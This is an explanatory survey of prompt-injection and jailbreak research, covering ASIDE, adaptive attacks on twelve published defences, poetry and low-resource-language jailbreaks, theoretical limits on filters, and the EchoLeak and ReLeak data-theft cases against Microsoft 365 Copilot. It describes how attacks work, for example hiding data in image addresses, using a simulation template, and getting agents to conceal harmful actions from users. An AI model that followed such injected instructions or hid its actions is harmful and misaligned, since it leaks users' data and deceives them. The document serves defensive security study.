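Hines and colleagues compare language models to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. People who learned to imitate the tones could make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. The researchers wanted a similar separation for language models but saw no straightforward way to build it.

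*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. In an ordinary model, the token "approve" starts out as the same vector wherever it appears. ASIDE splits the vector of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The developer's software decides which tokens are data, and nothing written in a CV can undo the rotation. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary tasks, without examples of attacks.

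Separation was 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in conventional models that had the same training and used markers and a prompt to identify the data. Indirect prompt injection was less effective on average, but it still sometimes worked.

| Set of attacks | Attack success rate, conventional models | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
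| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The averages hide large differences between models. On the in-distribution StruQ attacks, the rate fell from 47.0 to 8.1 percent for Qwen 3 8B, but only from 44.3 to 43.7 percent for Llama 2 7B.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the vectors inside Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, it was 100 percent accurate from the first layer. Yet 41.3 percent of the in-distribution StruQ attacks still worked on that model, so it often followed injected instructions even though information about where the text came from was available. In a telephone network with separate signalling, the voice line has no connection to the controls, whereas ASIDE's data tokens still pass through the same layers as the instructions and influence the same output, as they must for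 the model to use the data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the remaining challenge as making such labels effective "rather than merely decorative".

### No guarantee is not the same as no improvement

David C says only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process trusted and untrusted text together. The proof concerns a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool to depend on what untrusted text means, however it is encoded. The paper argues that finite training can't guarantee this for an unlimited number of encodings.

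Part of the proof asks how accurately anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal vectors. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best classifier would be wrong 1 percent of the time. Some overlap is certain for individual tokens at the input, because a word like "the" has the same vector in an instruction as in a CV. For vectors deeper in the network, which also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues have to assume an overlap. The perfect classifier in the ASIDE experiment suggests that this assumption can fail, at least on one test set.

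A more serious weakness is that the property doesn't match prompt injection very well. A model that approved every candidate whose CV contains a request for approval, whatever the encoding, would satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control because its decisions would depend only on the CV's meaning, yet every injection would succeed. Proving that a model can't guarantee this property therefore doesn't prove that it can't resist injection. David C's more modest argument doesn't depend on the proof. Current models have no mechanism that enforces the boundary, and training has so far only made violations less common.

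Making successful attacks less common can still matter a great deal in practice, and Pant and colleagues acknowledge that some defences work better than others. In the Gray Swan benchmark, repeated attacks were about twenty times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna as against Claude Opus 5, although neither model is guaranteed to resist them.

A complete remedy doesn't ensure security either. By the time SQL injection peaked around 2010, many websites depended on SQL and, according to David C, few had dealt with the risk. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. Buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that the computer runs as code, may be a closer precedent for prompt injection. Pant and colleagues note that no single defence was enough and that containing them took about thirty years of combined measures.

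### When the data is supposed to contain instructions

The CV is a relatively easy case, because the recruiter never wants the model to follow a candidate's instructions. Wallace and colleagues treated summarising and similar tasks the same way, and trained their model to ignore any instructions in the text.

Email is harder to secure because ordinary messages can contain requests too. In an example from Zverev and colleagues' 2024 paper, a user asks an assistant running on a Phi-3 model to summarise some emails. In one of them, Daniel, who is planning a team-building event, asks the recipient to suggest an activity and confirm that the email has arrived. The assistant sends the confirmation even though its instructions say never to act on requests in emails. Daniel wasn't attacking anyone, and Hines and colleagues call this "accidental" injection, where a model acts on instructions meant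 for a human reader.

But suppose the user had said, "Read Daniel's email and do what he asks." Sending the confirmation would then be correct, and an assistant that treated the email only as data couldn't do what the user asked. Zverev and colleagues designed ASIDE for systems where the developer can decide in advance which text is data, and excluded general-purpose assistants from its scope. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore all instructions on web pages, but described this as something to refine. They warned that never following lower-ranking instructions would make a model much less useful.

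Telling an assistant to do what Daniel asks also doesn't give Daniel unlimited authority. The user would presumably be happy for the assistant to suggest an activity, but not to send Daniel the company's customer list, unless perhaps he runs the sales department. The right response depends on who Daniel is, whether he really wrote the email and what the user had in mind. The assistant can't learn these things from a separate channel, which only shows that the request came from an email.

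OWASP's advice on sort orders suggests a partial solution, which is to limit outside input to selecting from options the developer has approved. An assistant could let an email trigger a reply to its sender and nothing else. The user would have to send the customer list personally on the rare occasions when Daniel should have it.

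## Published defences tested again by attackers who adapt

Hines and colleagues tested their ways of marking untrusted text without adapting the attacks to the defence. Researchers often test new defences this way, on a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences, including marking, with attackers who could see how the system responded and revise their next attempt. The defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

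Testing defences against attackers who adapt is an old rule in security. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows a system's design. Researchers working on image classifiers learned the same lesson when variants of known attacks kept breaking defences published at top conferences. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think tests of language models are now weaker than tests of image classifiers were ten years ago.

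### How the new tests worked

The twelve defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences change the prompt. Spotlighting is the marking method of Hines and colleagues, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
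- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if the key doesn't come back. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

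All the attacks worked by repeatedly proposing inputs, scoring the results, and keeping and revising the best ones. For most of the prompt injection tests, a search program had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new versions of an attack, eight at a time. A second model rated each version from 1 to 10 according to how close it came to working. Without this rating, the only feedback would be that an attempt had failed, and the search would be little better than guessing. The program could query the target up to 800 times in each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent doing office work encounters planted instructions.

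To test the jailbreak defences and some others, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which had five attempts per session and 32 sessions per test case. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents without knowing which defence, if any, was in place.

Automatic scoring can also go wrong here. One attacking model learned to score highly by repeating a string many times, which proved nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

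### What search programs and people achieved

In this table, an attack succeeds in a test case if the attacker finds at least one input that works.

| Kind of defence | Share of test cases in which automated attacks succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 95–99% |
| Training | 96–100% |
| Filters | 90–94% for three of them, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel: every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

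The benchmarks differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences, but they show that the earlier tests measured little of the defences' resistance to adaptive attacks. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2 percent on AgentDojo's standard attacks, and the search program raised it to 96 percent on the same benchmark. Even a model with no added defence can look secure on a fixed test. GPT-5 Mini resisted all the standard attacks, but the search program succeeded in 75 percent of the scenarios.

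MELON's two results show how much the defence benefits when attackers don't know how it works. An attacker who knew about the second run could write an instruction that applied only during the user's real task, so the two runs no longer matched.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favours the people, because up to 500 of them attacked each scenario and the program had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program.

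With image classifiers, by contrast, simple algorithms found adversarial examples far more reliably than people could. A program can calculate how a slight change in each pixel affects the result and adjust the image step by step. Words can't be changed slightly as pixels can, and replacing a single word can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues found such calculations unreliable for text and recommend attacks that work directly with wording.

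The competition's success rates per submission are harder to interpret because participants differed in skill and chose how often to submit. These factors could easily explain why the rate was higher with a defence than without one in 17 of 30 comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the rate was 23.8 percent with PromptGuard and 9.3 percent without a defence.

### One request, many wordings

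If each of ten words in a request has three synonyms, the request has 4¹⁰ versions, or about a million, even without changing the word order, language or genre. A fixed test contains only a few of them. The developer may also have trained the model on those few, in which case a good result is even weaker evidence of how the model handles the others. The search program tried other languages, misspellings, encodings, file formats and poems without being instructed to.

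Rewriting a harmful request as a poem is often enough to get a harmful answer. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent them to 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 62 percent of the poems drew a harmful answer, with one attempt each and no follow-up. To check whether this depended on the writers' skill, they had another model turn 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse. About 43 percent of these succeeded.

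The paper is unclear about how much worse this is than prose, giving a figure of up to 18 times in its abstract and up to three times in its introduction. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) gives exact counts for one open model, Qwen3-14B, on prompts from the same benchmark. The model gave unsafe answers to 563 of 1,200 requests in verse (47 percent) and 125 of 1,197 in prose (10 percent).

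Verse may not be the only cause, because the poems also make their requests less explicit by using metaphor and imagery. A prose riddle might work too. Language models judged most of the answers, and people checked 600 of about 60,000.

In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into languages with little training text, as *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) recounts. The problem remained in 2026, when *LSR* put the same harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90 percent of them in English but only 35 to 55 percent in the other languages. The test used 14 requests, so one changed answer moves a rate by about 7 percentage points. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates are not reliable.

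*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers evidence that a model can fail to refuse a harmful request even when it has the information needed to recognise the harm. A simple classifier could often separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal vectors, even in languages where the model rarely refused. Adding a vector derived from well-resourced languages restored refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, although the vector had to be added at greater strength for languages with less training text. The ASIDE experiment found a similar gap between the information inside a model and its behaviour.

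Testers can deliberately vary the wording of harmful requests, but a safety-trained model asked to rephrase one may refuse or distort it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) therefore relies mostly on machine translation software with no safety filter to prepare 370 requests in five fixed forms each, and sends every model the same 1,850 prompts. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) instead recasts known requests as tasks such as commentary or interpretation. Both tests cover more wordings than a single list does, but they are also fixed, so developers can train on them and attackers can use wordings they don't include.

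### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A larger public competition tested whether attacks that work in one place also work in others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them succeeded. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep its final reply from revealing this to the user.

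All 13 models were vulnerable. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The main results exclude the four scenarios of a trial round. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used ordinary software tools (4.8 percent of attempts) than against those that operated a computer through screenshots (3.1 percent) or wrote code (2.5 percent).

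These rates have an unusual denominator because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted only about a quarter of their attempts, so the overall success rate is 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions.

Dziemian and colleagues then re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5 percent worked against Opus 4.5, compared with 53 percent against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. Attacks transferred mainly from resistant models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one will therefore learn very little.

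Some attacks also carried over between scenarios with only a few words changed. The most successful template told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel, and versions of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in this group, which shows that one inventive person can create a problem for several companies at once.

Some successful attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Each attack ran only once per model in the transfer test, so its figures include this chance variation.

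The conditions favoured attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound for single-message attacks. The bound doesn't cover longer attacks, because attackers couldn't send a second message in the same conversation.

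### What theory says about filters

Two theoretical papers argue that some filters can't recognise every wording of a forbidden request, however much training they receive. Both papers rely on assumptions that limit how far their results apply to current products.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues start with models that write programs. A filter might have to decide whether a program would ever delete a file. If a line that deletes a file is added to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes the file only if the original finishes. A perfect filter could therefore tell whether any program will finish, which Turing proved impossible in general. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Sassaman and colleagues warned of the same limit for the most expressive input languages.

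The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines. It also concerns a filter that must be right about every program, so a filter may still classify most programs correctly or reject any it can't analyse.

Their second argument covers outputs of limited length. A user asks the model to encode its answer, so the filter receives only the coded text. If a text is forbidden, any coded version that the user can decode should be forbidden too. But if the filter allows some texts and forbids others, a user could pair each allowed text with a forbidden one and use the first as code for the second. Since the filter has no way to detect which codes the user has, it would have to forbid the allowed texts as well, so the only consistent choices are to allow everything or forbid everything.

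This proof assumes a model that can apply any code accurately and a filter that treats every possible code as a real threat. The second assumption is very strong. A user whose code is a list pairing harmless sentences with forbidden ones already has the forbidden sentences. To learn something new, the user needs a general cipher, and most ciphers produce output that looks like gibberish. A filter could block gibberish, but it would also block some legitimate data.

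Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no code. A user asks for several harmless parts in separate conversations, then combines them. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, so a filter that checks one answer at a time can miss the attack. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users. A system that can return only pre-approved answers would also avoid the second argument, but would be much less useful.

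Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a hidden request doesn't have to look like gibberish. They study a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. Most filters have to be faster, since a company has little reason to run a second model as large as the first on every prompt.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver receives two numbers, *r* and *n*, and has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. With *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, the result is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. When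 *n* is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find its two factors. The solver must then do all *t* squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. To disguise the result, the attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing words with random numbers, and replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. These also look random, so the program still writes an ordinary-looking prompt. The model can recover the numbers from the words, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

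If time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, this result follows for a model that Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose. They acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and carry out the requests inside. The theorem doesn't show that any commercial model does this, and it doesn't cover a filter that has as much computing time as the model or can examine the model's internal vectors. Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and point to a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

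They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even filters that run longer than the model. This result applies only when the filter can't recognise the harm by reading the answer, for example when a business plan has consequences that appear only once someone carries it out. It doesn't cover a filter whose target is easy to recognise, such as a particular account number.

The gap between filter and model already exists in a simpler form that requires no time-lock puzzle. The filter PromptGuard has about 86 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. A large model may be able to interpret a rare language or an encoding that a small filter can't.

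### What defences still achieve

Developers can reply that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable, because extra layers slow attackers down and expose them to detection. Nasr and colleagues deliberately asked only whether a well-resourced attacker could succeed, but their results include the number of queries the search program needed. The table gives the share of scenarios broken, with the median number of queries before the first success in brackets, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

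| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: broken (queries) | Tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: broken (queries) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (13) | 74% | 75% (58) | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 99% (14) | 75% | 47% (73.5) | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% (14) | 73% | 69% (38) | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 94% (21) | 72% | 75% (45) | 77% |
| Model Armor | 90% (22) | 59% | 56% (76) | 61% |
| Protect AI | 90% (30) | 39% | 81% (81) | 42% |
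| MELON | 89% (20) | 58% | 71% (110) | 66% |
| PIGuard | 71% (46) | 39% | 49% (82) | 54% |

With PIGuard, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than three times as long, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks. GPT-5 Mini without any defence slowed attackers more than Gemini did with PIGuard, with no loss of usefulness. Choosing a more resistant model therefore worked better than adding this filter.

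Nasr and colleagues conclude that models with prompting defences did no better than an undefended model. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting reduced the share of scenarios broken on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. Chance would not readily produce a difference this large in 80 scenarios, although the search program's success also varies considerably between runs. The researchers expect that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios too.

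Layering filters helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. But an adaptive attacker searches for inputs that both filters miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but they consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who don't search for such inputs.

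Limiting what an attacker can learn may be more effective. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model can see a defender's replies and change its approach each round. When they counted only the attacker's first message, 0 to 1 percent of attacks succeeded. A stranger who sends one email to an AI office assistant and never sees its reply is in roughly this position, unless they have practised on a similar system.

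Newer models also resist attacks much better. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks, 45 percent worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks predate Gemini 3 Pro, so nobody had adapted them to it, and part of the gain may disappear when someone does. Claude Opus 5 later did well against an attacker who practised on the test scenarios, though it still failed in some of them. General ability doesn't explain the differences between models very well. Across the competition, a model's score on a hard science test was only weakly related to its resistance, and the relation could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues attribute resistance mainly to how each company trains its models.

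Nasr and colleagues' automated tests left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. A planted instruction can't add a step to such a plan, so the attack would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers note that this protection works only for tasks an agent can plan in advance.

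## EchoLeak: data theft from an office assistant through an email

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send confidential data to a stranger. The attack got past several safeguards, and the recipient didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024.

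Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak and disclosed it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### The way in and the way out

When an employee asks Copilot a question, ordinary software searches the emails, files and chats that the employee is allowed to read. It puts the passages that seem most relevant into the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A stranger's email can therefore reach the model without anyone opening it, if it seems relevant to a question the employee asks.

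Copilot would rarely retrieve an email about one narrow subject, so the Aim researchers wrote a long one covering many everyday office topics (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). They didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but it retrieved the email in response to questions on various subjects.

The email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address. A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner can read that text in the server's log. If Copilot's answer included an image with such an address, the browser would request the image as soon as the answer appeared on screen, sending the data to the site's owner. Microsoft had safeguards against several of these steps.

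| Safeguard | Why it failed | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that screens incoming text for injections | The email was worded as a request to its human reader and never mentioned an AI | Language |
| Copilot's references to its sources | The email included a request not to mention it, and the model complied | Language |
| Filter that removes outside links from answers | It recognised only one way of writing a link | Web component |
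| Browser's list of permitted image sources | The list included a Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request | Web component |

All of these relied on the model's tendency to follow text from strangers, a weakness that also comes from language. The classifier's task was hard because inboxes are full of legitimate requests. Ravia considers a malicious email of this kind inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and adds that good collections of realistic injections for training classifiers are scarce.

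The link filter failed for a more familiar reason, which is that it missed some forms of link that the display software recognized. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that offers several ways to write a link. The browsers described by Sassaman and colleagues had a similar problem, as they interpreted the names in a certificate differently from one another. Engineers can list Markdown's link notations and correct the filter. They can also remove the Teams service from the list of allowed sites or stop it from fetching outside addresses.

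No customer is known to have lost data. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed this but doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. The copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has "No" under "Exploited". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but it was "real-world" only in that researchers attacked a real product. The general method wasn't new. The programmer Simon Willison described it at the time as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

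### What the repair changed

Microsoft deployed its fix in May 2025, about four months after the report. The fix ran on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory describes the flaw as "fully mitigated". Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public sources, report that Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts.

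Neither change altered how the model processes text, so any outside text that still reaches its context may influence the answer, as the CV could in the recruitment system.

Reddy and Gujral also listed the measures they expected to stop each part of the attack. They thought that marking outside text could keep the model from acting on the email, but they expected stricter lists of permitted addresses and human approval, rather than marking, to prevent the leak. They based these expectations on reasoning and ran no experiments to test them.

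They also propose excluding external emails from answers about internal matters unless the user asks for them. This design would stop EchoLeak. But an employee preparing for a meeting may want Copilot to compare a customer's emails with the company's own files, and that request would let the customer's text back in.

### Patching a memory error

Suppose a mail program reserves space for a 256-character subject line and copies the subject in without checking its length, so a longer one overflows the buffer. As with the 31-character user name, a programmer can add a length check that covers every overlong subject line, then resend the malicious email once to confirm that the program rejects it.

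Engineers could test the web components of Copilot in the same way, without involving the model. They could hand-write an answer that contains an external image in every Markdown notation, display it, and confirm that the browser requests nothing.

Resending Aim's email to the whole system would show much less. If no data leaks, the search may not have retrieved the email, the classifier may have learned that particular wording, the model may not have followed the instructions this time, or the browser may have blocked the image. Engineers could record what happened at each stage, but they would still need many runs to show that the model rarely follows this email's instructions, let alone those in a reworded one.

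Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent, and hopes that the narrower term will lead to specific defences. Ravia bases this hope on stack overflows, one type of memory error. Once programmers had a separate name for them, they could develop a specific defence, the stack canary. The program places a known value where an overflow would overwrite it, and stops if the value has changed.

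A program checks a canary by comparing two numbers. No similar comparison can detect a scope violation because, as with the approved CV, no code can trace the model's choice to the text that caused it.

### Reproducing a report

A vendor normally starts on a vulnerability report by repeating the reporter's steps. Microsoft's bounty terms, published by December 2024, required a Copilot vulnerability to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version, with clear steps. EchoLeak met the practical need behind this rule because the researchers had a working demonstration. A less reliable injection might not. If an attack works once in fifty attempts, an engineer who follows the steps ten times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it work.

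The engineer also needs conditions similar to those in the report. Whether Copilot retrieves an email depends on what else is in the mailbox and what the user asks, and Microsoft can change the service between the report and the test. Lohn and Hoffman predicted in 2022 that some machine-learning flaws would be specific to one user's system. They recommended that reports include working exploits because ordinary security scans would not find these flaws.

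*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that experts rate each flaw from 1 to 10 for reproducibility over repeated trials and rewordings, with separate ratings for severity, breadth and novelty. Such a rating would at least keep people from dismissing an unreliable attack as false. A raw count such as 3 successes in 50 runs, with the mailbox and date tested, would be more useful to whoever checks the repair.

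At a forum in July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) discussed a different problem, the flood of reports that AI tools were generating about ordinary software. Speakers asked reporters to supply a proof of concept, tests and, where possible, a proposed patch. An outside researcher can supply a patch for a faulty line in open-source code, but not for the way a company's model responds to email.

### What counts as a vulnerability

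In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that a model's response to adversarial prompts may look like a vulnerability but doesn't fit the CVE definition. According to the October 2025 minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group was drafting guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive a CVE number. The group similarly emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

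EchoLeak's entry follows this approach. It lists Copilot rather than GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Ravia says Copilot used. This is sensible, because the data left through Copilot and Microsoft could repair Copilot. But the model's tendency to follow instructions in outside text has no separate entry. As a result, nobody has to report whether that tendency has been reduced, and companies that use the same model in other products receive no warning.

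Microsoft introduced a separate severity scale for AI flaws in August 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). As of June 2026, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its consequences. An injection that steals another user's data is Critical if it needs no action by the victim and Important if it needs a click. Microsoft doesn't count getting a product to reveal its system prompt as a vulnerability, and it handles harmful content separately, without a severity rating. The same model behaviour can therefore be critical or of little interest, depending on whether the product has access to a mailbox.

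EchoLeak hasn't fitted well into CWE, the catalogue of weakness types. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it as command injection. By February 2026, Microsoft's record, as copied by the vulnerability database GCVE, had a broader category for software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in its output. That category describes the overlooked links but not the request in the email, which was written in ordinary sentences.

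A more suitable category, described in CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, covers flaws in how software builds prompts from outside data. According to that entry, a model often cannot tell which language in a prompt is malicious. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, used this category in October 2026 for a flaw in its own product, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. GitLab told customers to upgrade to one of three numbered versions or later. Customers can confirm from the version number that the fix is installed, but not that it will stop a reworded attack.

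### Two scores for the same flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical (*Narratives Mislead*, 2026). Microsoft gave EchoLeak a 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it a 7.5.

Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduce records that show where the Microsoft and NVD scores differ. Microsoft and the NVD both rate the attack as easy, remote and independent of any user action, which gives 3.9 points for exploitability. The NVD added 3.6 points for a serious loss of confidentiality, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component, which CVSS calls a change of scope. That change alone would raise the score to 8.6. Microsoft also judged that an attacker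 could alter some data, which brings its score to 9.3.

The disagreement about scope is understandable, because the answer depends on what counts as the vulnerable component. The mailbox and the files are outside the model, but arguably inside Copilot as a whole, which has permission to read them. The same question comes up with conventional programs, but someone can usually identify the component that contains the mistake.

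CVSS also has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. An analyst can mark an attack's complexity as low or high, but an injection that works 90 percent of the time and one that works 5 percent of the time could receive the same score. *CORTEX* (2025) cites earlier work that found CVSS limited where AI behaviour is dynamic or non-deterministic.

Scores still diverged in 2026 for SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, which let an attacker steal emails and files after the victim clicked a genuine Microsoft link. Microsoft scored it 6.5 and the NVD 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that the two differed over whether to count the click. Scorers could disagree about this for any web flaw. Microsoft nevertheless labelled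 SearchLeak critical, although its AI scale rates data theft that needs a click as Important. Microsoft treats that scale as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

### ReLeak: three more exits

"Fully mitigated" can mean that one particular attack no longer works or that all attacks of its kind no longer work. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows that in October 2025, four months after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft published a Copilot flaw with the same title and the same score of 9.3, based on the same judgements. Customers can't tell from the one-sentence descriptions how the two flaws are related.

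A clearer test came in December 2026, when the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three new attacks on the same product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the set, which the team named ReLeak. Each attack began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop it, and the model again followed the instructions. The data left by three different routes:

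- Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched the address.
- Copilot wrote the address into a document, and Microsoft's background software later fetched it.
- Copilot ran a short program that sent the data out directly.

Microsoft learned of the flaws between 29 July and 20 August and patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Each repair therefore took between four and sixteen weeks. Cato knew of no affected customers. In early December, only the flaw in running programs had a public CVE record, with a score of 8.6.

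None of the three routes used the Teams service, so the 2025 repair for EchoLeak may well have closed that one permanently. But the weakness in language remained, and the researchers found other ways to send data out. One of them, Bing, could have attracted attention earlier, because its domains were already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes how SearchLeak also sent its data through Bing. Microsoft had fixed that flaw by June 2026.

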